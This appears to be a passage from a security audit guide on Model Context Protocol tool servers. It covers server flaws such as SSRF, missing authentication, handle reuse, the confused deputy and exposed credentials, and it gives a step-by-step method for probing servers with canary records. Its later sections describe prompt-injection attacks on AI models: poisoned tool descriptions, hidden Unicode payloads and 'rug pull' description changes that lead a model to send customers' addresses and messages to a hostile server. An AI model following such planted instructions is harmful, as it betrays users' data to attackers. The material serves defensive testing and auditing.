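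The MCP server for Grafana, a monitoring product, needed two rounds of fixes for this flaw. The `X-Grafana-URL` request header specified which Grafana installation the server should contact. In July 2026, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) disclosed that an attacker without credentials could use the header to obtain the server's own Grafana token. Grafana changed the server so that it no longer attached the token to requests for other hosts. But Fogel's *Valid, But Never Issued* (2026), written for the company Pillar Security, showed that the server still made those requests, so an attacker could still exploit its position in the network. The caller could choose the destination, method and body, and then read the response. In a controlled set-up, two such requests obtained dummy credentials from a simulated metadata service. Grafana rated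 this second flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity.

If a tool needs only a few destinations, the simplest defence is a list of permitted ones. Otherwise, Syed recommends checking the IP address when the server connects, because a domain name can point to a harmless address when first checked and an internal one later. The server should check every redirect the same way. Network rules outside the program should also block internal destinations, in case the check has a bug.

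### Missing authentication and hidden tools

Many servers accept calls from anyone because their developers expected only their own assistant to call. That expectation made some sense when MCP mostly connected programs on one machine. The first version of the protocol had no authorization framework (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth, and later revisions tightened it, but a server from the first year may still be built on the old assumption. Authentication remains optional, so a server without it can still conform to the protocol.

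A server that doesn't authenticate callers gives each of them the access that its own credentials allow. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-records server meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Keeping the address secret offers little protection, since the SANS Internet Storm Center has observed scanners searching the internet for servers that answer MCP's opening message. A remote server should reject any request that lacks valid credentials before any tool runs.

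The server then has to decide what this caller may do. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that ask for authorization once, store the result and reuse it for all later callers. If one employee logs such a server in to a company's cloud account, the next program to call it acts with that employee's access, without stealing a password or token. The server should store each authorization under the identity of the caller who obtained it. A stored login does little harm on a local server with a single user, so an auditor needs to check whether a second caller can reach the server before reporting the login as a vulnerability.

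Hiding tools instead of restricting them is a protocol-specific version of the same mistake. A server may omit a tool from the list it sends to some callers but still run it when they call it by name. A retailer with a read-only key that does not see `close_ticket` in its list could still learn the name from documentation or a colleague with more access. The developer has mistaken the list for an access control. The server has to check permissions again when it receives the call, whether or not it listed the tool.

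### Akamai's review of official servers

Researchers at the cloud and security company Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool and presented the results in 2026. They looked at how each server authenticated callers, what its tools could do and how it sent commands to the system behind it. Security practices varied widely because the protocol leaves these choices to developers; the researchers had expected a common baseline. They published flaws in three servers, all of which connect models to databases.

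The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for dashboards and real-time reports, had more protection than most. It verified a signed token from each user, assigned the user one of four clearance levels and checked every query before running it. The function that ran queries took a query and a database name, among other parameters. The server did not check the name before placing it in front of the query in the final SQL text, so a caller could put whole SQL statements in the name. The validator made this worse by examining only the first part of the query.

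According to Akamai, an attacker with access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the Doris database. The researchers contacted Apache on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December. The flaw, CVE-2025-66335, affects version 0.6 and earlier of the server. It shows why an auditor has to follow every argument to the place where the server uses it. A review that only confirmed that the server had authentication, clearance levels and query checks could have passed it.

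Apache Pinot is another analytics database, and StarTree makes an MCP server for it. When its operator turned on HTTP, the server listened on every network interface of the machine and required no authentication. Anyone who could reach it could run its tools, including one that executed SQL. The server checked only that queries began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data, which didn't limit the tables a caller could read. Akamai says the flaw can lead to a full remote takeover of the database. The details it gives directly support a narrower conclusion, that an outsider could read any table, which is still serious when the database holds a company's production data.

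Akamai contacted StarTree on 30 September 2025, and two weeks later the server had OAuth as an option. Enabling OAuth lowers the severity because an outsider then needs a login, but the weak query check is still in the code and an operator can leave OAuth off. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, has the maximum severity score of 10. An auditor who finds this server in use should check both the authentication setting and the version number.

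The third server manages databases on Alibaba's cloud service, RDS. One of its components has a single tool, `get_table_struct`, which takes a question and returns the most similar entries from an index of table structures. A model can use these to write correct queries. The component listened on every network interface without authentication, so anyone who could connect could retrieve table names, column definitions and other details. This leak is smaller than the other two because it exposes the structure of a database but not its contents, though knowing the structure would help an attacker plan an injection.

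Alibaba heard from the researchers on 17 November 2025 and decided eight days later not to patch the flaw, which it classed as "not applicable". Akamai then took the case to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure. The flaw, CVE-2026-9680, affects every version of the component. Anyone who runs it has to restrict access to it themselves.

Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem, but it doesn't say how many of the roughly 300 servers had flaws of any kind, so its review doesn't establish how common flaws are. The findings show that even an official server from a well-known project can have an elementary flaw, and that reporting a flaw doesn't guarantee a fix.

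### Session identifiers and state handles

Some developers treat a session identifier as proof of who sent a request. An attacker who obtains or guesses another user's identifier can then impersonate that user, and some servers have allowed impersonation even without the identifier.

Fogel found that Grafana's MCP server accepted any identifier in the right format, including one the researchers had made up. A caller without credentials could use such an identifier to list and run the tools, and the server carried out the requests with its own Grafana account. The server appeared to require a login because it rejected malformed identifiers. Grafana replied that it had shipped the server without authentication for incoming calls and considered adding it an improvement, not a vulnerability fix. It accepted the report on 10 August 2026 and released optional token authentication the same day.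 The new version also logs a security error if an operator exposes the server beyond its own machine without authentication.

Grafana's position is reasonable for a server that only its operator can reach. For an exposed server, it makes no practical difference whether the missing check counts as a vulnerability or a missing feature, and an audit report should list it either way.

Model Context Protocol's older guidance prohibited using sessions for authentication. The July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, but a server has the same flaw if it accepts a state handle without checking that the handle belongs to the caller. The caller can then read or change another user's data.

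Under the old design, a developer might have checked the caller at the start of a session and relied on the session afterwards. Now there is no start, so the server has to make the whole decision each time. If a caller sends `search_tickets` a handle for the next page of results, a safe server will:

1. verify the access token, including which service it is for;
2. take the caller's identity from the token and ignore any identity in the arguments;
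3. check that this caller may use `search_tickets`;
4. look up the saved search under the caller's identity and the handle together, and refuse the request if nothing matches.

Besides this combined key, the current guidance recommends random handles that expire. These are harder to guess and useful for less time, but the server still has to check who owns them. That check relies on the identity in the token, so it can't distinguish between a retailer's customers if they all share one token.

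Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that hostile text in a ticket or a tool's response can make a model reveal a handle, and calls such a handle a valid credential. The handle is a valid credential only if the server skips the fourth step. If the server performs that check, an attacker gains nothing by sending the handle from another account. The attacker could still steer the victim's own assistant into using it. The client has to stop that attack, because the server would receive a legitimate handle from a legitimate caller.

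Some advice predates the current protocol. Syed, for example, tells servers not to process tool calls until the opening handshake is complete. This made sense for older versions, in which some servers skipped checks if a caller left out the handshake. The current version has no handshake, so an auditor who applied the rule would report every conforming server.

### Tokens issued for another service

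An OAuth access token normally includes an audience, which is the service the token is for. A server is vulnerable if it checks that a trusted issuer signed the token and that the token hasn't expired, but doesn't check the audience. Suppose a retailer's employees use the same login provider for the support desk and a calendar service. If the ticketing server ignores the audience, anyone who runs or breaks into the calendar service can use the tokens employees send there to read tickets.

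Some servers go further and forward the client's token to another service, which a developer may see as a convenient way to act for the user. The protocol forbids this practice, which it calls "token passthrough". The second service may rely on the MCP server having already checked the token. Its logs can record the wrong source for a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token can also use the MCP server to reach the data.

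A server must reject any token not issued for it. To call another service, it should obtain a separate token. Since June 2025 the protocol has also required clients to name the intended server when they request a token, according to Dhamsania. This helps only if the server checks that the token was issued for it.

### The confused deputy in proxy servers

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In MCP the term often refers to a flaw in proxy servers, which connect many clients to another company's API. Suppose the ticketing company's server also gives assistants access to files at a cloud storage company. The storage company sees the ticketing server as one application with one fixed identifier, however many assistants use it. If the server also lets new clients register themselves, the following attack may work:

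1. A user connects a legitimate assistant and approves the ticketing server's access to their files. The storage company records the approval in a browser cookie.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the ticketing server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login results.
3. The user opens a link from the attacker, which starts a login for the new client.
4. The storage company recognizes the cookie and the identifier, so it skips the approval page.
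5. The ticketing server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token.

The attacker can now reach the user's files through the ticketing server. Its developer wrongly assumed that a user who had approved the server had also approved every client that connects through it. To prevent the attack, the server must show its own approval page before it contacts the storage company. The page must name the client, the access it requests and the address that will receive the result. The server must also record approvals separately for each client and reject any return address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

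Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers for this and related flaws and found at least one in each. In 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register a client with any return address. In 72, the approval page didn't show the user where the result would go. Eighty-one of the 119 accepted logins without a working version of PKCE, which uses a one-time secret to tie a login to the program that started it, so that someone who intercepts the authorization code can't use it. Seven passed the return address through the user's browser in a form an attacker could edit. The researchers didn't take over any real accounts, but nine of the flaws they reported have received CVE numbers.

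These proportions apply to a narrow group. Zhou and colleagues found 2,428 servers with OAuth and kept only the 1,118 that appeared to let clients register themselves. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, often because of strict company access controls. The remaining 119 are probably less secure than average. The July 2026 revision deprecated this form of registration and recommends that clients publish a description of themselves at a web address they control. If a separate company runs the login system, that company is responsible for fixing some of these flaws.

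### How many servers are exposed or flawed?

Researchers have measured vulnerabilities in tool servers in two ways. Zhou and colleagues, Padilla, and the internet-scanning company Censys, in *MCP Servers on the Internet*, contacted live servers. Sun and colleagues, Huang, Dai and colleagues, and *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access in local servers, analysed published code.

| Study | Sample | Result |
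|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers, confirmed from 28,715 candidates in two security search engines | 41% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key and 30% used OAuth |
| Padilla | 464 live servers on 21 July 2026, from server directories, package registries, certificate logs and search engines | 106 servers (23%) required no credentials to call a tool |
| Censys | 12,520 services found by scanning the public internet, as of 28 April 2026 | 687 offered control of the system, such as running commands |
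| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 open-source repositories | 106 confirmed new flaws in command execution, file paths or outgoing requests |
| Huang, Dai and colleagues | 6,137 servers | 46% had missing, cached or reused authorization |
| *My Credentials, Please* | 4,292 local open-source servers, from listings in nine registries | 2,818 servers (66%) had potential flaws |

Zhou and colleagues provide the best available figure for exposure. It comes from a large sample and separates servers with no authentication from those with a weaker form of it. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found only one that wasn't a real MCP server. The search engines can't reach private networks, so the 41% applies only to publicly indexed servers. Most of the open servers the researchers examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations, and the customer-records server was the only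 one they found with real sensitive data, so the 41% doesn't measure how many servers leak something valuable.

Padilla's lower figure may reflect the different mix of sources. It also dates quickly, since 42% of the servers had disappeared three days after the count. Padilla's more prominent number is that 91.8% of the 414 tested servers lacked OAuth. This is easy to misread as the share without authentication, but it includes servers that use keys or fixed tokens. The tests also excluded servers that rejected every connection attempt, so open servers are overrepresented.

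Censys counted 12,520 servers on 28 April and reported more than 21,000 on 6 May. It had begun collecting this data only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed. Censys classified services by the names of their tools, without running the tools. About 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command`, but a name doesn't show that the tool works. Censys also suspects that at least one alarming server was a honeypot, a decoy for attackers. Padilla also gives the number 687, but for tools that run shell commands across 640 servers. Two such different counts are unlikely to match exactly, so Padilla's figure needs checking.

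The code studies seem to conflict even more. *My Credentials, Please* flagged two-thirds of the servers it examined, while Sun and colleagues confirmed about one flaw for every 376 repositories. The first figure counts warnings from an automated analysis, many of which may be harmless. The second counts only flaws that a model triggered in a test. It also leaves out authentication problems and tools whose purpose is to run commands, and it covers only servers written in JavaScript, TypeScript or Python. Since a server has to be safe against direct callers too, a flaw that no model can be made to trigger still counts. The true rate therefore probably lies between these figures, which are too far apart to give a useful estimate.

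Published vulnerability records can help auditors decide what to check first. As of February 2026, *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) had confirmed that 24 of 119 CVE records concerned the Model Context Protocol. Most of the 24 involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, and most were of high or critical severity. The sample is small and reflects what researchers chose to look for, but it suggests that ordinary input handling deserves at least as much of an auditor's time as newer, protocol-specific flaws.

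### Credentials in code, logs and configurations

Servers hold keys and tokens for the systems behind them, and some developers leave these where others can read them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched 5,659 server configurations published on the directory mcp.so and found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Some owners had misunderstood a template and pasted in their own token for servers unrelated to GitHub. The rate is low, about one token per 600 configurations, but each working token could let an attacker change the server's code or tool descriptions for everyone who uses it.

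Keys also turn up in source code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) names two servers, Excel Master and dify-for-dsl, with working keys for language-model services written into the program. Anyone who reads the code can use such a key at the owner's expense. The owner has to revoke the key, because deleting it from the current version leaves it in older copies.

A tool server can leak secrets through its logs, which are easy to overlook. One server described in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) wrote all of a request's headers, including an access token, to a debug log. People with no right to the token could then read it in a local file or a central logging system. Developers can prevent this by removing secrets before anything is logged. The study also treats placing an API key in an outgoing request header as a leakage risk. Many services are designed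 to receive keys this way, so an auditor should report it only if the request goes to the wrong service or travels unencrypted.

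## How is a server probed for data it should withhold?

A tester checks a tool server for leaks by sending extraction probes, which are requests for data the sender should not receive. The tester writes each probe as a protocol message and reads the raw reply, with no model in between. In *MCP in Burp Suite*, Kirkpatrick (2026) describes how the security firm TrustedSec came to work this way. Its testers had usually reached MCP servers indirectly, by trying to control an application's model and its tool calls. Then a customer whose server had to be publicly reachable asked for an assessment of the server itself.

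Testing a server through a model can miss a flaw, for example because the model leaves part of the server's reply out of its answer. In a demonstration from Escape's *LLM security testing*, a notes server had a tool that opened any path it received, and a hostile note contained an instruction to fetch a file from outside the notes folder. The model leaked the fake key in that file in about seven of ten runs, and never when the note was clean. The tool returned the file whenever the model requested it. A single test through the model would therefore have had roughly a three in ten chance of missing a flaw that one direct request to the tool exposes.

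### Why most servers have no system prompt to reveal

Most tool servers have no system prompt and no model to interpret a request for one, so asking for it, as testers of chat assistants often do first, doesn't show whether the server withholds data. If a tester sends "show me your system prompt" to `search_tickets`, the support-desk server looks for tickets containing those words and finds none. An auditor who records this as a successful refusal is mistaken, because the server only ran a search. If the server stores prompt templates, the tester can request them by name with `prompts/get` and check whether it returns any that the caller isn't allowed to have.

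The exception is a server that calls a model itself. The tester can probe for that model's system prompt through any argument that reaches the model, using the same methods as for a client. If an older server still uses sampling, a tester acting as the client can read the prompt the server sends.

Even a server with a model needs ordinary access checks. The package deepseek-mcp-server lets callers chat with a model, and over HTTP it kept every user's conversations in one shared store. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55604*, any caller could use one tool to list all active session identifiers and a second to read or continue another user's conversation. The attack required no login and no manipulation of the model.

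### The seven steps

The table lists the probes in order. Each one needs a control, usually a similar request that should succeed, because otherwise a refusal might only mean that the token had expired or that the tester had misspelled an argument.

| Step | Protected item | Expected refusal | Evidence of a leak | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List tools, resources, prompts and server information | Entries and internal details meant for authorized callers | An authentication error, or public entries only | A private entry, key or internal address | An authorized caller gets the full list |
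| 2. Repeat under each identity and compare | Entries reserved for certain roles or customers | The reserved entries are missing | A reserved entry in the wrong list | Each identity gets the entries it should have |
| 3. Call a tool the identity was not shown | The tool's data and actions | A permission error, or the error for a made-up tool name | A result from the tool | A permitted identity makes the same call successfully |
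| 4. Test each argument according to what it reaches | Other rows, files, internal addresses, the machine itself | A validation error, or no effect | Extra rows, a planted file, or a request at the tester's own address | An ordinary value works |
| 5. Request another account's planted record | The record's contents and existence | The reply for a record that doesn't exist | The canary | The owner retrieves the record |
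| 6. Reuse or alter a state handle | The stored work behind the handle | An error for an unknown handle | The other account's data | The owner uses the handle successfully |
| 7. Inspect error messages | Paths, keys, queries and other users' data | A short error that helps the caller correct the request | Any protected item in the message | The operator's log confirms that the intended error occurred |

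Servers must also limit how often callers can use tools, so a refusal late in a long run may come from the rate limiter. Repeating the control after the probe usually shows whether it did.

### Comparing lists and calling hidden tools

In *Your MCP Server Is an Attacker's Dream*, a playbook drawn from real assessments, Mahajan recommends making the first inventory without credentials to see what leaks before login. Mahajan's checklist requires servers to reject every unauthenticated request for the tool list. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark of security rules for agent software, says instead that a public catalogue is not in itself a protocol vulnerability. The second view fits a protocol that makes authentication optional. Before the test starts, the auditor should have the operator write down who may see which entries, so that they don't argue about it afterwards.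 A key or an internal address in a tool description is a leak under either view.

A server can return lists in pages, so the tester has to follow each cursor until none remains. The Model Context Protocol specification also allows tools to return links to resources that don't appear in `resources/list`, so the tester should collect those links from tool results as well.

The support desk could be tested with four identities: a caller without credentials, a read-only key for one retailer, a full key for the same retailer, and a full key for a second retailer. Mahajan describes a platform that had defined roles but still returned all 79 of its tools to every key. The tester can also change the client name in the request's metadata. This name is only a description that the caller supplies, so a server that shows more tools to "admin-console" than to "retail-assistant" wrongly uses the name as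 a credential.

The specification forbids servers from varying a tool list by connection or by earlier requests on that connection. Each list has a `cacheScope` field, and the value "public" allows shared intermediaries to store the reply. If the list varies by caller and the server labels it public, a cache could give one caller's list to another. The tester should bypass caches when comparing the lists returned to different identities, since a stored reply can hide a difference between them.

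Next, the tester picks a tool that one identity can see and calls it as an identity that can't. The tester also calls a made-up tool name for comparison. If the made-up name returns "unknown tool" but the hidden tool returns an error about a missing argument, the server has revealed that the hidden tool exists. It may also have skipped the permission check, or it may check arguments before permissions. A second call to the hidden tool with valid, harmless arguments shows which.

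The same test applies to gateways, which connect callers to many servers. Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}* describes a gateway that let any logged-in user call a restricted server's tools if they had the server's identifier. Administrators had limited those servers to certain groups, but the gateway didn't enforce those limits at that address.

### Choosing tests for each argument

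Before sending attack strings, the tester should find out where each argument goes, from the tool description, the source code or the operator. Sending every known attack string to every argument wastes time and can do damage.

If a tool's input reaches a database query, the tester can compare an ordinary search with one that includes a condition that is always true. Extra rows suggest that the server ran the condition as part of the query. The server could also have discarded a filter it couldn't parse and returned everything, so the tester should run a third search with a condition that is always false. If the true and false conditions produce different results, the database has probably evaluated them.

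For file-name inputs, the operator can plant a canary file just outside the permitted folder, as Escape did with its fake key. The tester then requests that file and, as a control, a permitted one. The tester does not need to request the machine's real password or configuration files.

For addresses, the best target is a web server that the tester controls, because a request arriving there proves that the tool contacted it. If the tool is supposed to fetch public pages, the tester should also place a second web server inside the staging network and see whether the tool can reach it. Padilla tested live servers for access to cloud metadata and treated an extra delay of more than five seconds as confirmation. One server took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline call. Such a delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't show that the server obtained or returned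 any credentials.

The tester also has to read what arrives at the controlled address. Mahajan describes a platform with one tool that listed stored credentials without returning their values, and another that could send a request to any address with one of those credentials attached. With only a low-privilege key meant for a chatbot, an attacker could send every stored secret to an outside server without any of them appearing in an MCP reply. A tester who examined each tool separately, or looked only at the replies, would have missed this.

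If an argument may reach a command shell, the tester can add a harmless command to it that contacts an address the tester controls. This contact is better evidence that the command ran than the server's reply, which may not include the command's output.

### Two accounts and one canary ticket

Testing whether one customer can read another's data requires at least two accounts. For the support desk, the ticketing company sets up two invented retailers, Shop A and Shop B, on a staging copy of the server. In Shop A's account, the tester creates a ticket for order TEST-90417 containing the text "lantern-orchid-5528", a canary that exists nowhere else.

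The tester then sends the same request with each shop's token. Without the metadata that every request carries, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_tickets",
    "arguments": { "query": "TEST-90417" }
  }
}
```

The request contains the order number but not the canary. Many programs repeat the search terms in their replies, so a search for the canary itself could produce a false alarm. Shop A should receive its ticket:

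```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "1 ticket found. TEST-90417: lantern-orchid-5528"
    }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

Shop B should receive the same reply as for an order that doesn't exist:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "No tickets found." }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

Shop A's reply shows that the ticket exists and that the search works. Shop B should also search for one of its own tickets, because a suspended account would also find nothing. If Shop B's reply contains the canary, the server has leaked Shop A's data. A reply such as "you may not view this ticket" is a smaller leak, since Shop B can infer from it that the order number is in use.

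*MCP Bug Hunting*, a practitioner's guide, describes a researcher who used the same design. The researcher planted a recognizable message from an administrator's account, then read it through the MCP server from an account with no permission to see messages. The company's web application checked permissions, but its MCP tools didn't.

The tester has to repeat the test with every tool that accepts an identifier, since one tool may check ownership while another doesn't. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* demonstrates this on a deliberately vulnerable support-desk server. A newly created account called a status tool, which returned the range of ticket numbers. The server stopped that account from reading or editing other users' tickets but let it delete one. The confirmation included the deleted ticket's title, which contained a customer's name that the account couldn't get through the reading tool.

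Some tools accept an identity as an argument, in a field such as "requester" or "owner". Shop B should put Shop A's identifier there and see whether the reply changes. Mahajan found an IT support platform where someone with an employee's key could gain an administrator's authority this way. But if a retailer's customers all share one key, this test can't show whether the server separates them.

### Reusing and altering state handles

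To test handles, the tester gives Shop A enough tickets to fill two pages, with the canary on the second. Shop A's search returns a handle for the next page. Shop A uses the handle first to confirm that it works, and then Shop B sends the same one. The specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability", so Shop B should get an unknown-handle error. The tester can then change one character of the handle and send it from Shop A. If the server accepts the altered handle, its handles may be easy to guess.

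Servers without authentication need a different test, because anyone who holds a handle can get the data. The tester checks that handles are long and random and that they expire after a stated time.

A server that pauses a call to ask the user a question may return a `requestState` string, which the client sends back with the answer. The tester should decode this string, because an unreadable string isn't necessarily encrypted. The example in the specification is ordinary Base64 text containing a city name. According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, the protocol requires protection against tampering when the string affects authorization or business logic, but only recommends tying it to one caller. A server that accepts an altered string in such a case breaks a protocol rule. If it accepts one caller's string from another, the auditor can report a departure from recommended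 practice, and also a leak if the first caller's data comes back.

An older, experimental feature for long-running tasks included a request, `tasks/list`, that listed them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers removed the request because servers can't safely limit it to one caller without sessions. If a server still supports it, Shop B should check whether Shop A's tasks appear in the list.

### Reading error messages

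Earlier steps will already have produced many errors, and the tester can trigger more by sending malformed messages, such as one with an unknown method or a missing identifier. A safe server replies with a standard error code and a short explanation. The tester checks the replies for internal paths, database queries, credentials and stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it failed. Padilla reports exposed tokens or similar secrets on 18 of 414 servers, in places such as error messages and tool replies.

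Automated tests can easily misread MCP errors. When a tool rejects an argument, it returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, so a script that checks only for protocol errors would count the rejected call as successful. The error code for a missing resource also changed from -32002 to -32602 in July 2026, so a script that checks only for the old code might report a correct refusal as unexpected behaviour.

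### Permission, staging data and destructive tools

The tester needs written permission from whoever operates the server. The retailer can't give permission for the support desk server, because the ticketing company runs it and holds other retailers' data there. The permission should also cover any system behind the server that the probes may reach. A staging copy with invented records is the safest target if it uses the same code and access rules as the live server. If the tester must use the live server, the canary records and both accounts should be set up for the test.

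Mahajan sorts tools into read-only, state-changing and destructive before probing them, limits active tests to the operator's own resources, and cleans up afterwards. Servers can label their tools this way, but under the protocol, clients should not trust labels from untrusted servers, so a tester should confirm them with the operator or in the code. When testing a tool like `close_ticket` or Bishop Fox's deletion tool from Shop B's account, the tester should target only a disposable ticket they created in Shop A's account.

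When testing live servers, Padilla also ran no denial-of-service tests, allowed at most three simultaneous connections to each shared hosting platform during discovery, and kept only the minimum user data needed to classify a flaw. These limits also suit a contracted audit. They reduce harm, but testers still need permission.

### What internet sensors have recorded

People already perform the first step of this procedure on servers they don't own. In late 2025, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, described an experiment in which scanners found each of several decoy MCP servers within days, but nobody sent an MCP-specific attack. Techzine reported on an investigation in which reconnaissance of MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic by the end of January 2026.

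Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. The host still received valid MCP `initialize` messages from 49 addresses, more addresses than for any other category of scanning in the logs. Some requests were for configuration and credential files that coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor create.

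Santander Pelaez concludes that the scan was broad and distributed, not the work of one researcher. The logs make this plausible, but one operator can use many addresses. Some of these messages may have been harmless, since Padilla sent the same handshake to find servers to study, as did Zhou and colleagues. A server that supports only the July 2026 revision may not answer this handshake, but a scanner could just as easily send `server/discover`.

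A decoy that responds to requests shows more about what attackers want. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarizes an experiment from May to July 2026 with an MCP server that required no login. About 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 communicated over MCP, and 24 of those (4%) exploited it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Activity rose from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July, and attackers later used three stolen credentials against a live cloud account. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* also reports sustained attacks on MCP decoys over 90 days. The decoys differed too much to give a growth rate, but GreyNoise's finding that nobody was exploiting MCP servers is out of date.

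An attacker has also broken into the MCP server that the German web host Mittwald offered to let customers' assistants manage their hosting accounts. According to David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, the attacker found a flaw in the server, read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects.

Operators can detect such probing only if they log it. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) found that many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none. The agency recommends recording a traceable sequence of actions with their sources, and detecting repeated requests, malformed requests and authorization failures. An authorized test produces all of these events, so the auditor can compare the times of the probes with the operator's log and report any probes missing from it.

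## Which vulnerabilities belong to the client, its system prompt or the model?

Even if the ticketing server passes every probe, the retailer's assistant can still send a customer's data to the wrong place. The cause is then in the client's code, the system prompt or the model. People filing bug reports often call all three kinds of fault "prompt injection", although each needs a different fix.

A client software flaw is a mistake in the application's code, such as running a command that arrived in a server's reply. The client's developers can patch it. A system-prompt flaw is a secret or access rule that the developers put in the prompt and relied on the model to protect or enforce. They have to move it out of the prompt. A model flaw is a failure to tell instructions from data, as when the model acts on a sentence in a ticket or tool description as if the retailer had written it. Training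 can make this less likely but has not eliminated it.

### Unsafe handling of server replies

A server can attack a client through parts of a reply that never reach the model. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, lists five published vulnerabilities in MCP software, two on the client side. A malicious server triggers the first, the code-execution flaw in the adapter mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514), through the login address it sends. The second, in the desktop client 5ire (CVE-2025-58357), meant that content from a compromised server could trigger scripts in the page that displays the chat.

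Links need similar care. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a malicious tool description told the model to write a link labelled "Click here" that led to an attacker's site. The code editor Cursor displayed the link without its destination, while Continue, an extension for Visual Studio Code, revealed the address when the user hovered over the link. The retailer's chat window could show the full address next to every link, which would help even when the model has followed the attacker's instruction.

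### What approval screens leave out

Approval protects users only if the screen shows what the client is about to send or accept. Huang and colleagues rated how well seven clients displayed a tool call's arguments. Only Cline, another extension for Visual Studio Code, got the top rating. Cursor and Langflow got the lowest, and the other four displayed arguments only partially.

The text of a tool description on the screen can also differ from the text in the model's context. Rashidi built a server and a client that exchanged real MCP messages, then tried eight ways of delivering hostile text, using tool names, descriptions, argument schemas, error messages and changes made after approval. All eight delivered the text to the client unaltered, ready for the model's context. Four got past a filter that searched for suspicious strings.

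One of those four was also invisible to a human reviewer because it used Unicode's TAG block, a set of characters that common programs don't display but a model still receives. The reviewer could read the whole description on screen and approve it without noticing anything wrong.

Rashidi got the same results with three independently written Python server libraries, so the problem isn't a bug in one of them. However, the experiment used a reference client, and some commercial clients may already remove hidden characters. It also measured whether the text arrived, which doesn't show that a model would obey it. In any case, a client should remove or visibly mark hidden characters, then give the reviewer and the model the same text.

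### Tool poisoning, step by step

Suppose the retailer connects its assistant to a second server, run by a parcel-tracking company that turns out to be hostile. A tool poisoning attack could go like this:

1. The parcel server lists a tool called `track_parcel`. After an ordinary explanation, its description tells the model to put the customer's home address and recent messages in an optional "notes" argument.
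2. The client adds the description to the model's context unchanged, alongside the refund rules.
3. A customer asks where order 4471 is.
4. The model chooses `track_parcel` and fills in "notes" as the description told it to.
5. The client sends the call. The server stores the notes and returns the correct delivery date.

The customer gets a useful answer and has no reason to suspect anything. The client delivers the attacker's instruction and the model follows it, so the attacker doesn't need a protocol bug or a stolen password.

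*MCPTox* (2025), an early benchmark for poisoned tool descriptions, distinguishes this attack from hostile text in a tool's output. A poisoned description influences the model's planning before any tool has run, so a client that checks only the results of tool calls would miss it.

### When an approved description changes

A server can also wait until the retailer trusts it, which makes the attack a rug pull:

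1. The parcel server offers a harmless description, and the retailer's developers approve it.
2. Weeks later, the server replaces it with the poisoned one.
3. The client fetches the tool list again and overwrites its old copy.
4. The model reads the new description with the next customer's question.

Rashidi found that MCP didn't require a new approval for any of the eight techniques, including a change made after the user had approved a benign version. An MCP server can notify the client that its tools have changed, but the notice is meant to make the client refresh its copy, not ask for consent.

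Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, examined how the official software kits implement this notice. In the mid-2025 specification, a server that has declared support for the notice "should" send it, so a kit may leave it out. The TypeScript kit sends the notice when a developer updates a registered tool. The Python kit has a function to send it, but the code that adds a tool never calls that function. A developer who changes a tool with the Python kit has to send the notice separately, or connected clients may not detect the change.

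Yang, Bai and Lu call the result silent prompt injection. They reported it to the MCP security team, which replied, "We agree that servers should declare this as a best practice." The difference between the kits matters mainly for honest servers, whose clients may keep using an outdated description if they aren't notified of a change. An attacker controls the server's code and can suppress the notice with either kit, and a client that does receive it may load the poisoned text sooner.

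The same study counted 275 clauses in the specification and found that only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements. Across ten official kits, its automated analysis reported 1,270 clauses as missing and labelled 1,265 of them exploitable, so the label does little to separate security flaws from harmless omissions. The analysis was also least accurate for the Python kit, where a manual check of 20 reported omissions found seven mistaken. The evidence for the missing notice is stronger because the researchers traced it in the code, though the kit may have changed since then.

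A client that compares new definitions with the approved ones doesn't need the notice. It can store a fingerprint of each definition, including the argument schema, and withhold a changed tool until someone approves the new version. The comparison doesn't detect a server that keeps its description but starts misusing the data it receives.

### Interference between servers

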